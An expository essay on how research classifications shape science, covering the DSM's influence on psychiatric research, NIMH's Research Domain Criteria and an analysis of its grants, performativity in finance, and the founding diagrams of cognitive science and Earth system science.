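Reification means treating a provisional category as a real thing that exists independently of the people who defined it. For example, a teacher asks why a boy can't sit still, and a psychologist replies that he has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Taking this as an explanation is a mistake, because restlessness is one of the behaviours the psychologist used to make the diagnosis. *ADHD and reification* compares this mistake to what logicians call the nominal fallacy, the belief that naming something explains it.

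Reification is a mistake made by whoever uses a category, and it does not require any change in the people classified. A geologist could reify a type of rock. Reification can also reinforce itself. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* describes how studies that use a category produce findings about it, and how those findings make the category seem more solid and discourage researchers from developing another.

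### Performativity and its opposite

In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studies how economic theories affect markets. He examines the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, market prices often differed widely from the formula's. Traders began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices to look for options that were too cheap or too expensive. Within a few years, market prices were much closer to the formula's.

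MacKenzie reserves the strongest sense of performativity for cases where using a theory makes the world fit it better. It isn't enough that people use the theory or that using it has some effect. Trading also became cheaper and easier in those years, as the theory assumes, so it is hard to say how much of the improved fit came from the sheets.

Using a description can also make it less accurate, an effect MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. In the 1980s, many investment funds adopted portfolio insurance, which was based on the same theory and required them to sell as prices fell. The theory assumed that prices move without sudden jumps, but in October 1987 these funds' sales may have helped to cause such a jump by turning a fall in the market into a crash. Since then, option prices have departed from the formula in a persistent pattern.

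### How the DSM came to control research

The first two editions of the DSM were slim, intended mainly for health statistics, and had little influence on research. *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) says their vagueness became a serious problem once psychiatrists had different drugs for different illnesses. Lithium, for example, helps people with bipolar disorder but not those with schizophrenia. In the 1970s, schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain, and nobody could be sure whether the patients differed or only the way doctors diagnosed them.

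The third edition of the DSM, published in 1980, gave each disorder a checklist. Its designers wanted diagnoses to be reliable, so that two doctors examining the same patient would reach the same one. They had much less evidence that the diagnoses were valid, meaning that each picked out a distinct illness with its own causes. Some rules were therefore precise but arbitrary. The DSM required six months of illness for schizophrenia, while the World Health Organization's ICD-10 later required only one month of certain symptoms.

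Patients diagnosed with major depression can have very different symptoms. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither of those two, which leaves 227 ways to qualify. Two patients with the same diagnosis might share only one symptom. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the third edition, as saying he chose five because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

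Precise rules also produced residual categories. In a later essay, *Psychiatric diagnosis*, Hyman points out that someone with the symptoms of schizophrenia for less than six months needed a different diagnosis, so the manual's designers created "schizophreniform disorder" and then treated it as an illness in its own right. Patients who did not fully meet the criteria for any disorder received a "not otherwise specified" diagnosis. Under the fourth edition, doctors diagnosed "eating disorder not otherwise specified" more often than anorexia or bulimia.

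The people who wrote the manual knew it was provisional. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* recounts how Allen Frances and colleagues, working on the fourth edition, warned in 1990 that many people were treating criteria based mostly on expert opinion as if they defined real entities. The manual also included cautions about its use, but Hyman thinks they had little effect and may not have been read.

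Hyman directed NIMH from 1996 to 2001 and saw how the manual affected research at several stages:

- The panels that reviewed grant applications almost always required DSM criteria.
- Journal editors and referees generally required them too.
- The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, took DSM diagnoses as the scientific consensus on which conditions a drug could treat.
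- Scientists often judged animal experiments by how closely the animals' behaviour resembled a DSM disorder.

Most researchers understood that the DSM's categories were provisional, but Hyman writes that the categories "controlled the research questions they could ask, and perhaps, even imagine". He calls the result an "unintended epistemic prison". Each group had a reason to keep asking for DSM diagnoses as long as the others did, much as libraries had a reason to share a cataloguing scheme.

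Schizophrenia drugs are his clearest example. Existing drugs reduced hallucinations and delusions but did little for the poor working memory that kept many patients disabled. The DSM criteria did not mention such cognitive problems, so the FDA said it could not, on its own, recognise them as a target for drug treatment. NIMH had to bring the FDA, universities and drug companies together for a series of meetings before companies had a route to approval.

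The DSM also limited what researchers could learn from their data. Many genetic studies in the 1990s collected only enough information about each patient to make a DSM diagnosis. When the results were negative, researchers could not regroup the patients by other traits, such as memory or sleep. Hyman acknowledges that the genetic methods of the time were inadequate, so better descriptions of the patients might not have helped.

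Researchers could even make the categories look tidier than they were. NIMH's *About RDoC* explains that many people who meet the criteria for one disorder also meet those for others, and that studies often exclude such people to get a "pure" group. The remaining patients fit the manual better than patients in general do. This resembles performativity, but the exclusions change only the sample and leave people outside the study as varied as before.

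### The Research Domain Criteria

NIMH's alternative was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). The institute's 2008 strategic plan called for new ways to classify mental disorders for research, and a working group led by the psychologist Bruce Cuthbert began to develop them in 2009. More than 200 scientists contributed. RDoC starts from the normal functions of the mind and brain, such as responding to threats, and treats illness as a disturbance of them.

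The framework has three main elements. A domain is a broad area of functioning, and a construct is a more specific function within it that researchers can measure on a range from normal to abnormal. A unit of analysis is a kind of evidence about the construct, such as genes, brain circuits, behaviour or a patient's own report. NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders* says the institute introduced five domains in 2010 and added a sixth in 2018.

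| Domain | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Negative valence | Fear, threat and loss |
| Positive valence | Working for rewards and enjoying them |
| Cognitive systems | Attention, memory and cognitive control |
| Social processes | Understanding other people, recognising faces |
| Arousal and regulation | Alertness and sleep |
| Sensorimotor systems | Starting and controlling movements |

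NIMH arranged these elements in a matrix, with constructs as rows and units of analysis as columns. The two dimensions work like facets. A researcher might study fear through brain circuits, heart rate or questionnaires, or combine several of these in one project.

Thomas Insel, who directed NIMH from 2002 to 2015, brought the framework to public attention in April 2013, a few weeks before the fifth edition of the DSM came out. In his blog post *Transforming Diagnosis* (Insel, 2013), he called the manual "at best, a dictionary" and announced that "NIMH will be re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". A clinical trial might now recruit everyone at a mood clinic instead of only the patients who met the criteria for major depression.

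Insel's scientific argument was that researchers could not find better categories while they judged every new test by the old ones. Suppose, for example, that one brain process causes loss of pleasure in 30 of 100 patients with depression, 30 of 100 with bipolar disorder and 30 of 100 with schizophrenia. A perfect test for this process would identify all 90, but it would look useless as a test for depression. It would miss 70 of the 100 depressed patients, and 60 of the 90 people who tested positive would have a different diagnosis.

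Later research gives this argument some support. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of psychosis in which 28% of patients with schizophrenia did not differ significantly from healthy people on cognitive tests. But 46% of those with psychotic bipolar disorder, usually considered a mood disorder, had moderate or severe impairments. A researcher interested in cognition would do better to measure it directly than to infer it from the diagnosis.

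The press reported Insel's post as a rejection of the DSM. The subtitle of Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* said he had replaced it with nothing. Two weeks later, Insel and the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association issued a joint statement on their shared interests (reproduced in Dx Revision Watch's *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect*, 2013).

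### What NIMH went on to fund

*Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) examined whether the institute's grants had changed, using 8,897 research projects that NIMH first funded between 2003 and 2023 at a total cost of $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. Perlis had a version of GPT-4 score each project on all six domains from its title and abstract, with 0 if the abstract did not address the domain, 0.5 if it only mentioned it and 1 if the domain was a focus. The model also scored how far each project combined several diagnoses, which psychiatrists call transdiagnostic research.

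Like a fixed definition of nanotechnology, this method applies the same test to every year, including the years before RDoC existed.

To check the model, Perlis scored 150 abstracts for each category without seeing its answers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa ranged from 0.64 for the sensorimotor domain to 0.83 for the social domain, and was 0.66 for transdiagnostic research. About 20% of projects were transdiagnostic. If Perlis and the model had each given that label to 20% of abstracts at random, they would have agreed on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of abstracts. A kappa of 0.66 therefore corresponds to about 89% agreement. This is good enough for broad trends, though the model was compared with only one person's judgement.

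The share of transdiagnostic projects grew the most, by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Positive valence gained 0.5 points a year, and the cognitive, social and negative valence domains gained 0.2 to 0.3. Perlis concludes that NIMH's emphasis on RDoC seems to have had its intended effect.

The trends are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it, because they are averages over two decades and RDoC did not exist for the first several years. A stronger test would compare the rate of change before and after 2010, preferably with grants from a funder that did not promote the framework. Some applicants may also have changed how they described their research without changing the research itself. In *U.S. institute maintains support for diagnoses based on biology* (DeWeerdt, 2018), Jane Roberts, a psychologist who studies a genetic condition related to autism, said she had always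 worked this way and could now present her research under the RDoC label.

Perlis also compared what the projects produced. The table gives the results for the 6,636 projects that began before 2019, because newer ones had less time to publish. A project's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. An odds ratio below 1 means a patent was less likely. Figures in brackets could easily be due to chance.

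| Focus of the project | Difference in number of papers | Difference in h-index after five years | Odds ratio for a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative valence | (−0.34) | (−0.09) | 0.58 |
| Positive valence | (−1.20) | −0.49 | (0.92) |
| Cognitive systems | (+0.90) | +0.59 | 0.65 |
| Social processes | −2.39 | −1.35 | 0.12 |
| Arousal and regulation | (−0.51) | (+0.29) | (0.96) |
| Sensorimotor systems | (−0.26) | (−0.10) | (1.09) |
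| Several diagnoses | +3.27 | +0.43 | 0.38 |

Perlis adjusted these figures for each project's starting year, grant type, total funding and whether it had one or several lead researchers. The results were similar among all 8,897 projects, except that the shortfall in papers on positive valence was slightly smaller, at 1.13, but statistically significant.

Transdiagnostic projects produced more papers but fewer patents. Perlis suggests that psychiatrists were enthusiastic about the new approach but found it hard to turn into a product. Drug approval may be part of the reason, because companies usually test a medicine for a particular diagnosis. Patents are a narrow measure, since only 2.6% of all projects had one.

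The comparison doesn't show whether RDoC produces better science than the DSM. A study of fear in patients with a single DSM disorder could count as negative valence research, and many such studies predate RDoC. Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a subject, so a social project may have a lower h-index because it has fewer potential readers.

### Did NIMH replace one constraint with another?

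For *Psychiatry and the Sociology of Novelty*, Pickersgill (2019) interviewed sixteen influential scientists and clinicians in the United States and Britain, including journal editors and current or former officials of NIMH and the American Psychiatric Association. Several liked RDoC as a stimulus for research. A former NIMH leader said it freed investigators from the "cognitive tyranny" of the DSM. But one American scientist complained that psychiatry had gone "from diagnosis to a new boxology".

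Many objections to RDoC were about power. A journal editor called it an "executive decision" by people who controlled the money, and a senior researcher said the questions were interesting but objected to "the enforcement part". A prominent British psychiatrist said American colleagues were privately hostile but believed they had to accept it to get funding. British researchers, who mostly relied on other funders, could ignore it.

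Others doubted that the framework would help patients. One of its constructs, "frustrative nonreward", refers to how people react when they repeatedly fail to get a reward. A senior member of the American Psychiatric Association had read the definition many times and still didn't understand it, and pointed out that nobody had decided how strong this reaction must be before a doctor should treat it.

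Pickersgill chose people for their influence, so the interviews do not show how common these views were. Some interviewees had helped run the organisation that publishes the DSM. The complaints are better evidence of how prominent researchers saw the policy than of how NIMH chose which research to fund.

NIMH's leaders reply that they never imposed RDoC. Sarah Morris, then associate director of NIMH's RDoC unit, told DeWeerdt that the institute had never required the approach or stopped funding research on DSM disorders. Only about half of the grants from one NIMH division had used the framework since 2016. NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that applicants may use DSM categories. RDoC projects have no separate budget, apart from calls specifically for RDoC research. Morris and colleagues also argue that European funders' interest in similar approaches shows that scientists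 are not adopting them only to please NIMH.

But a funder can influence applicants without a formal rule. The DSM did not require anyone to use it for grants either, yet reviewers did. Insel's announcement gave applicants good reason to expect DSM projects would be at a disadvantage, and the FAQ still asks applicants studying a DSM disorder to explain how they will deal with differences among the patients. Success rates for comparable RDoC and DSM applications would help settle the dispute, but NIMH publishes data only on the projects it funds.

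The institute's leaders have conceded part of the criticism. Morris and colleagues write that the field may have come to rely too much on the matrix, which "risks ending up in the midst of another prescriptive system". They now play down its contents and ask researchers to treat the constructs as examples. *RDoC more than a decade later* notes that their 2022 article also dropped the early description of mental illnesses as "brain disorders". RDoC is still in use, and a recent NIH call for research on more precise diagnosis describes the call's aims as consistent with the framework.

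### Which mechanisms can affect a research field

Psychiatrists, like other researchers, could read their field's classification, argue with it and sometimes help to write it, but this did not protect them from reification. Most knew that DSM categories were provisional but still recruited patients by them, because they risked losing a grant if they didn't. Reification can therefore persist in a field's rules even when few of its members believe in the categories. Criticism may change little until funders and editors change what they accept.

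Looping can also occur, because authors, unlike their finished papers, can respond to a subject code by writing the next application differently. NIMH and its applicants went through something like a full loop when the institute published a matrix, researchers began to use its terms, critics objected, and the institute revised how it presented the framework. Tsou's question is useful here, because Roberts had adopted the framework without changing her approach. Researchers also have more influence over the scheme than most patients have over a diagnosis, so they can revise it on purpose instead of waiting for experts to notice that researchers have changed.

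Performativity is possible wherever funders allocate money by category. If a funder creates a programme for research on reward, scientists may form teams, hold conferences and cite one another's papers. Ten years later, an analyst who groups papers by their citations might find a distinct field of reward research that was barely visible before. As with nanotechnology, better instruments might also explain the change.

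A field map can also become less accurate because people act on it. Perlis found that only 3.9% of projects focused on arousal, the domain that includes sleep. If NIMH considered this too little and doubled the share, the figure would soon be out of date. That would be a success if the map was meant to reveal gaps, but anyone who used the old figure to choose a neglected topic would be misled.

### The plan for the next DSM

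Psychiatrists' dissatisfaction with the DSM did not end with the fifth edition. Hyman (2023), in *The Biology of Mental Disorders*, still called the widely used diagnostic manuals "conceptually confused". In January 2026 the manual's publisher proposed a substantial redesign in five papers, which the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises. An assessment would have four parts:

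- contextual factors, such as income, culture, stage of life and how well the person functions from day to day
- biological factors, including biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological process) once there is enough evidence for them
- one or more diagnoses, which could be broad or specific
- symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

One of the papers gives the example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The doctor would record all three diagnoses and their severity, along with the patient's low income, history of childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, unusual brain activity and general anxiety.

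The plan combines categories with several other dimensions, as a faceted scheme does. Its committee accepts that DSM disorders are not natural kinds but wants to keep diagnoses because doctors have to choose among a limited number of treatments. Cuthbert, who led the development of RDoC, helps lead the group on biomarkers. Few biomarkers are ready for routine use. One biomarker is a protein associated with inflammation. About 27% of people with depression have raised levels of it, and they may respond better to certain antidepressants than to the most common type.

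The committee also wants to publish the manual online and update it continuously, instead of waiting many years for a new edition. This would make errors quicker to correct, but researchers would have to record which version they used. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the criteria for a change in the patients. The proposed name, Diagnostic and Scientific Manual, would keep the initials DSM.

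Broad diagnoses could reduce the need for residual categories. A doctor who knows only that a patient has psychosis could record that, just as a physicist can choose a general PhySH concept when no narrower one fits. But for these diagnoses the committee expects to use existing billing codes, many of which include the word "unspecified". Awais Aftab, the psychiatrist who reviewed the plan for Psychiatric Times, wants to keep that word out of the diagnoses' names so that doctors and researchers do not treat these patients as less important.

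Aftab also criticises the plan for having no separate place for personality and other psychological traits, which therapists use to choose and adapt treatments. To counter reification, he suggests that the manual show how strong the evidence is for each diagnosis. It currently presents schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder on equal terms, although psychiatrists have far better evidence for schizophrenia.

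## Cognitive science and Earth system science: two drawings that defined a field

Cognitive science and Earth system science each had an influential drawing early in their development. Psychiatrists, by contrast, had been diagnosing patients for generations before the National Institute of Mental Health drew its matrix of mental functions. A 1978 report to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation mapped who could contribute to cognitive science, the study of the mind, by drawing six disciplines as a hexagon. In the 1980s a NASA committee instead mapped what Earth system science studies, drawing the Earth as a network of physical, chemical and biological processes.

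Scientists still reproduce both drawings decades later, which makes it tempting to credit them with creating the fields.

### A hexagon for the Sloan Foundation

The psychologist George Miller helped write the 1978 report. His paper *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003) dates the start of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That day, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their "logic machine", Noam Chomsky explained his new theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of something larger.

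By 1960 several universities were working in the field under different names. Harvard called it cognitive studies, Carnegie Mellon called it information-processing psychology, and La Jolla in California called it cognitive science. The name didn't matter much until 1976, when the Sloan Foundation became interested. The foundation had just finished a successful programme on neuroscience and wanted to connect research on the brain with research on the mind. Two of its vice-presidents chose the name "cognitive science" and set up a programme.

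In 1977 Miller learned that a foundation staff member was considering recommending an investment in artificial intelligence. He argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would be spent on computers and that artificial intelligence was only part of a much larger movement. The foundation was sensitive to complaints that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so it welcomed a proposal that would benefit more people. Miller told the foundation that the movement involved at least six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy.

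The foundation assembled a committee from these disciplines to report on the state of the field, and the committee met once, in Kansas City. The members knew their own subjects and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others, but after hours of discussion they became unwilling to judge one another's work. Each therefore summarised their own discipline, and Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker patched the summaries together.

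Their report had one figure, the hexagon. Each corner is a discipline, and a line between two corners means that researchers were already using the tools of both in a well-defined area. For example:

- Psycholinguistics joined psychology and linguistics.
- Computational linguistics joined linguistics and computer science.
- Cybernetics joined computer science and neuroscience, because its researchers used concepts from computing to model the brain.
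- Studies of how the brain evolved joined neuroscience and anthropology.

Six disciplines can form 15 pairs, and the committee drew lines for 11 of them. By 2003, Miller believed one could find respectable research for all 15.

The drawing gives each of the six disciplines its own corner, although Miller considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central and the other three peripheral. He also called the division "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward", since each discipline had inherited its way of looking at the mind by historical accident.

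After a second committee reviewed the report, the foundation gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years. One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. The foundation did not follow up the programme, and some participants later questioned whether it had worked.

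### Did the six disciplines come together?

Four decades later, *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) tried to answer that question with data. The paper distinguished a multidisciplinary field, whose members draw on several disciplines but stay within disciplinary boundaries, from an interdisciplinary one, whose members combine the disciplines into a coherent whole. In their view, cognitive science had begun as a multidisciplinary field and was supposed to become an interdisciplinary one.

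They used four indicators:

- the departments of the authors of all 1,020 articles that the journal *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000
- the journals that cited *Cognitive Science*, or that it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- the subjects in which teachers of cognitive science had earned their doctorates
- the courses that universities required for a degree in cognitive science

The results for authors' departments were lopsided. Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, quotes the main figures:

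| Department | Share of authors' affiliations in *Cognitive Science* |
|---|---|
| Psychology | More than 50% |
| Cognitive science | Less than 10% |
| Computer science | 8.5% |
| Neuroscience | 7% |
| Philosophy | 3% |
| Anthropology | 1% |

The citations were similarly unbalanced, with psychology journals dominating and anthropology and philosophy journals missing. The number of journals closely linked to *Cognitive Science* by citation fell by 23% between 2000 and 2014. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) reports that the university data included no teacher with a background in anthropology and no compulsory anthropology course. Universities also disagreed about what a cognitive science degree should contain.

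Núñez and colleagues took their standard of success from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In their closing paragraphs, reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *What happened to cognitive science?* (2024), they explain that a successful research programme has a hard core of assumptions, which researchers protect by adjusting less important hypotheses. Cognitive science began with the assumption that thinking is a kind of computation, but its own members challenged and partly refuted it. Núñez and colleagues concluded that the field had failed to become a coherent science, and asked what employers should expect a graduate in cognitive science to know.

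Other studies support the finding about psychology. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, used the references in *Cognitive Science* to divide the journal's history into three periods. Authors built up an interdisciplinary literature in the 1980s and developed it in the 1990s, but in the 2000s the journal moved back towards cognitive psychology. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, found that 57% of first authors in two leading cognitive science journals from 2012 to 2022 came from psychology departments, almost the same as the 59% in *Psychological Science*, a general psychology journal.

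### The argument over what counts as success

*Topics in Cognitive Science*, another journal from the same society, published eleven commentaries on the article. Several commentators accepted that psychologists dominated the field but disagreed about what this meant.

Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, denied that the founders had ever wanted a single theory. She wrote to Don Norman and Allan Collins, who had helped to start the journal and the society. Norman replied that he had never expected one coherent view of cognition. Collins said he had not thought about it and had just wanted a journal for theoretical exchanges between psychology, artificial intelligence and computational linguistics. Gentner also pointed out that the 1978 report defined the field by the shared research objective of discovering what the mind can represent and compute, and how the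 brain does so.

These recollections are useful, but Norman and Collins gave them about forty years later, after reading an article that called their field a failure. Miller, by contrast, recalled "the original dream of a unified science" and admitted that it still appealed to him, although he had come to prefer the plural "cognitive sciences". The founders probably had different hopes, and the hexagon did not require them to choose, since its lines fit either a merger or occasional collaboration.

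Gentner thinks a single theory would have harmed the field. In the early years, most cognitive scientists assumed that the mind works with symbols. In the 1980s, some began to model it with networks of simple connected units, and the journal published their papers despite fierce arguments. A field with a protected core might have rejected them. But Gentner shares the worry about psychology. She had found that psychologists wrote roughly a quarter of the papers in a sample of issues from 1978 and more than half in 2008. She wants reviewers to stop demanding experiments on people in every paper, because that demand puts computer scientists at a disadvantage.

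Bender, who works on reconnecting anthropology with cognitive science, objected to the choice of journal. *Topics in Cognitive Science* publishes groups of articles on chosen themes, and 13 of its 42 themes from 2009 to 2018 included some anthropology. Of 442 articles on these themes, 55 (12%) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. But Bender acknowledges that its editors recruit work from outside the mainstream. The figures therefore show that anthropologists will contribute when editors seek them out, and this is consistent with their near absence from the other journal.

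Bender also argues that citation counts miss anthropology because anthropologists often publish in books. One article in *Cognitive Science* about how people in Madagascar understand death cited 51 works. More than half were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals.

There are also fewer anthropologists than psychologists. According to Bender, the main American associations have over 118,000 members in psychology and 10,000 in anthropology, a ratio of about 12 to 1. In *Cognitive Science* the ratio of affiliations was more than 50 to 1, so the sizes of the two professions explain only part of the gap. The rest may reflect a lack of interest, since studying cognition has never been a major part of anthropology.

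Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, criticised the method that Núñez and colleagues used to group journals by their citations. Hierarchical clustering joins the two most similar journals, then joins that pair to the next most similar journal or group, and continues until all the journals are in one tree. Each journal ends up on a single branch. A journal that draws equally on psychology, linguistics and computing should have links to all three, but it is placed with only one, most likely psychology, because so many authors cite psychology. Physicists met the same limitation with their tree of codes. Schunn adds that, even in these trees, the main cognitive science journals formed a tighter group over time and moved further from traditional cognitive psychology.

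Schunn also thought physics was the wrong model. Cognitive psychologists still disagree about why people forget, a question they have studied since 1880, and nobody says their discipline has failed. A small department can't cover six subjects well, so it makes sense for one to specialise in linguistics and another in neuroscience. If every department relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would damage them all. This is a good defence of variety in research, but employers still can't learn from it what a degree in cognitive science means.

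In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) rejected the criteria altogether and said the field was thriving in research and education. Núñez and colleagues answered the commentaries in *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin'* (2020). They repeated that staying multidisciplinary was different from becoming interdisciplinary, and that the field still lacked a balance of disciplines, a coherent core and a consistent curriculum.

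Coltheart objects that an author's department is poor evidence of what a paper is about. In his example, Jerry Fodor, Merrill Garrett and Thomas Bever studied how people understand complex sentences. The three were a philosopher, a psychologist and a linguist, but their paper used only linguistics and psychology. Three psychologists could have written an equally multidisciplinary paper.

The fields that authors choose when they submit a paper are better evidence, but psychology's share depends on whether an analyst counts choices or papers. In 2021 the journal received 393 submissions, whose authors chose 537 fields in total. Psychology made up 45.6% of these choices, or about 245, so authors chose it for about 62% of the papers.

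Psychology has also changed. Gentner says that cognitive science made it acceptable for psychologists to propose detailed theories of what happens inside the mind and build computer models of it. Some of what looks like a takeover by psychology may therefore be the spread of cognitive science into psychology departments. These psychologists kept calling their work psychology as it changed, whereas scientists often relabeled existing work as nanotechnology. Abburu and Mukherjee found that eight of the ten most common keywords were the same in cognitive science and psychology journals, which fits either a takeover by psychology or the spread of cognitive science. Those ten were only about 6% of all the keywords in the cognitive science journals, so the rest could differ a good deal.

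On balance, the data show that psychologists dominate the field, but not that the field has failed. A fairer test of the hexagon would count the papers that combine each of its 15 pairs of disciplines and see which pairs have become more common. In both 2020 and 2021, about 41% of submissions to *Cognitive Science* fell under two or more fields. Some of these would not count as linking two of the hexagon's disciplines, because the journal lists artificial intelligence separately from computer science.

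### NASA's diagram of the Earth system

Earth system science is the study of how air, water, ice, land and living things interact across the whole planet. *The emergence and evolution of Earth System Science*, by Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, traces the field to a series of reports in the 1980s, when ozone depletion and climate change had convinced many scientists that they needed to study the Earth as one system. In 1983 NASA set up an Earth System Science Committee to support the planned Earth Observing System satellites and the research that would use them. In 1986 the committee, chaired by Francis Bretherton, produced a diagram that scientists usually call the Bretherton diagram.

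The boxes in the Bretherton diagram represent parts of the Earth system, such as ocean circulation or land ecosystems, rather than disciplines such as oceanography or chemistry. Arrows show how one part affects another. One group of boxes covers the physical climate, and another covers the biogeochemical cycles, in which carbon and other substances move between living things, air, water and soil. According to Steffen and colleagues, the diagram was the first of its kind to connect the two groups.

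A reader can start anywhere and follow the arrows:

1. People burn coal and oil, which adds carbon dioxide to the air.
2. The carbon dioxide warms the climate and changes where rain falls.
3. Forests and ocean life respond to the new conditions.
4. They then absorb more or less carbon dioxide than before, which changes the climate again.

Steps 2 to 4 form a feedback, a chain of effects that returns to where it began. The human activity in step 1 is a forcing, an influence from outside the loop.

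Scientists can turn many of these arrows into equations. If E is the carbon that people emit in a year, L the net amount that the land absorbs and O the net amount that the ocean absorbs, then the amount of carbon in the air changes by

ΔC = E − L − O.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people emit 10 billion tonnes, the land absorbs 3 billion and the ocean absorbs 2 billion. The air should gain 5 billion tonnes. If the measured gain is only 4 billion, someone has measured a flow wrongly or left one out. The hexagon allows no such check, because the links between disciplines such as linguistics and philosophy are not quantities that must balance.

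Large research programmes formed around the same processes. In 1986 the International Council for Science established the International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme, with core projects on the carbon cycle in the oceans, ecosystems on land, atmospheric chemistry and the water cycle. Another project combined and modelled the results. In 2001 a joint conference of this programme and three others drew 1,400 people from 105 countries. Three of the four merged in 2015 to form Future Earth, while the World Climate Research Programme remained separate.

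Scientists also developed computer models that included more of the connections. General circulation models calculate how energy and materials move between the air, oceans, land and ice, and increasingly include living things. Models of intermediate complexity represent the same main processes in less detail, so researchers can simulate hundreds of thousands of years and compare the results with evidence of past climates.

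### People in a single box

The Bretherton diagram put all of humanity in one box. Arrows led out of it for three forcings (carbon dioxide, pollution and changes in land use) and back in for their effects on people. A climate scientist could use these arrows to ask what would happen if emissions doubled. But the box was empty, so nobody could use the diagram to ask why emissions might double, or whether a government would tax them after a series of bad harvests.

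This was a reasonable simplification for a committee planning satellites, which can observe a cleared forest but not the trade policy that made clearing it profitable. The single box became a problem when scientists wanted to explain human behaviour as well as measure its effects.

In 1992 the Consortium for International Earth Science Information Network, an American research organisation, published a counterpart called the social process diagram. It divided human activity into several connected parts, including population, economic systems, political institutions, technology, and people's knowledge and preferences. These connections are harder to put into equations. Carbon emissions can be measured in tonnes, but the effect of people's values on their political institutions has no obvious unit.

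Research programmes were also slow to include social scientists. The International Human Dimensions Programme, which studied the social causes and consequences of global change, began in 1996, ten years after the programme on the geosphere and biosphere. In 1999 Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber, who led one of the modelling groups, was still urging colleagues to integrate human activity into their work. They later changed their definition of the Earth system to include human processes.

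Steffen and colleagues, including Schellnhuber, complain that the separation continues in the models. General circulation models usually take future emissions from scenarios other researchers prepared. Some of those scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine an economic model with a simplified climate model. Researchers rarely connect the economic part to a full climate model so that each affects the other, although a group at MIT did so early on.

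They therefore redrew the diagram to make humanity one of the main interacting parts of the system, with production and consumption at its centre and culture, values, institutions and knowledge influencing them. They admit it is hard to tell whether a large computer model could include such things. The new drawing is a goal for the field, whereas much of the original described connections that scientists already had some idea how to calculate.

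### Mapping contributors or mapping the subject

The hexagon was good for assembling a committee. A foundation could see which departments to contact, and an anthropologist could see that anthropology had a place. The Bretherton diagram is much less helpful for this, because several professions might claim the soil and the diagram doesn't show a funder which one should study it.

But the hexagon cannot show which work belongs to cognitive science. Coltheart points out that an engineer who builds a face recognition system for passport control may have no interest in how people recognise faces, and that much of neuroscience has nothing to do with the mind. Each corner of the hexagon therefore includes much research that is irrelevant to cognitive science. On the Bretherton diagram, a process belongs if it affects the others on the timescale the user is interested in. Steffen and colleagues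 leave out most of the Earth's interior because it matters more over longer timescales.

A gap also means something different on each map. The 1978 drawing of cognitive science left four pairs of disciplines unconnected, but nothing important was necessarily missing, since two disciplines may have little to offer each other. A missing arrow on the Bretherton diagram can make a forecast wrong. For example, a model that omits the effect of warming on forests could misjudge how much carbon dioxide will remain in the air.

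The hexagon also links disciplines only in pairs, so it can't show any of the 20 groups of three that its six disciplines could form. This may not matter much in practice, because Gentner expects most productive collaborations to involve two disciplines, or three at most. More seriously, the hexagon has no corner for researchers in education or for those who compare human thinking with that of other animals, though both groups have become part of cognitive science.

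A research organiser could use the two kinds of map as facets, giving each project one label for the process it studies and another for the disciplines involved. This could reveal, for instance, that only physicists were working on a process that also depended on plants, which neither map would show by itself.

### How much did the drawings change?

The histories of both fields come largely from people who helped build them. Miller helped write the report with the hexagon. Steffen and colleagues say that wide use of the Bretherton diagram helped their field grow, but their article also credits the work of two of its authors. Such people know what happened, but they may overestimate the importance of their own work.

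The order of events is a useful check, because a drawing can't have caused anything that came before it.

| | Hexagon (1978) | Bretherton diagram (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Under way before the drawing | MIT symposium (1956), Harvard centre (1960), Sloan programme (1976), the journal *Cognitive Science* (1977) | International Geophysical Year (1957–58), World Climate Research Programme (1980), NASA's committee and satellite plans (by 1983) |
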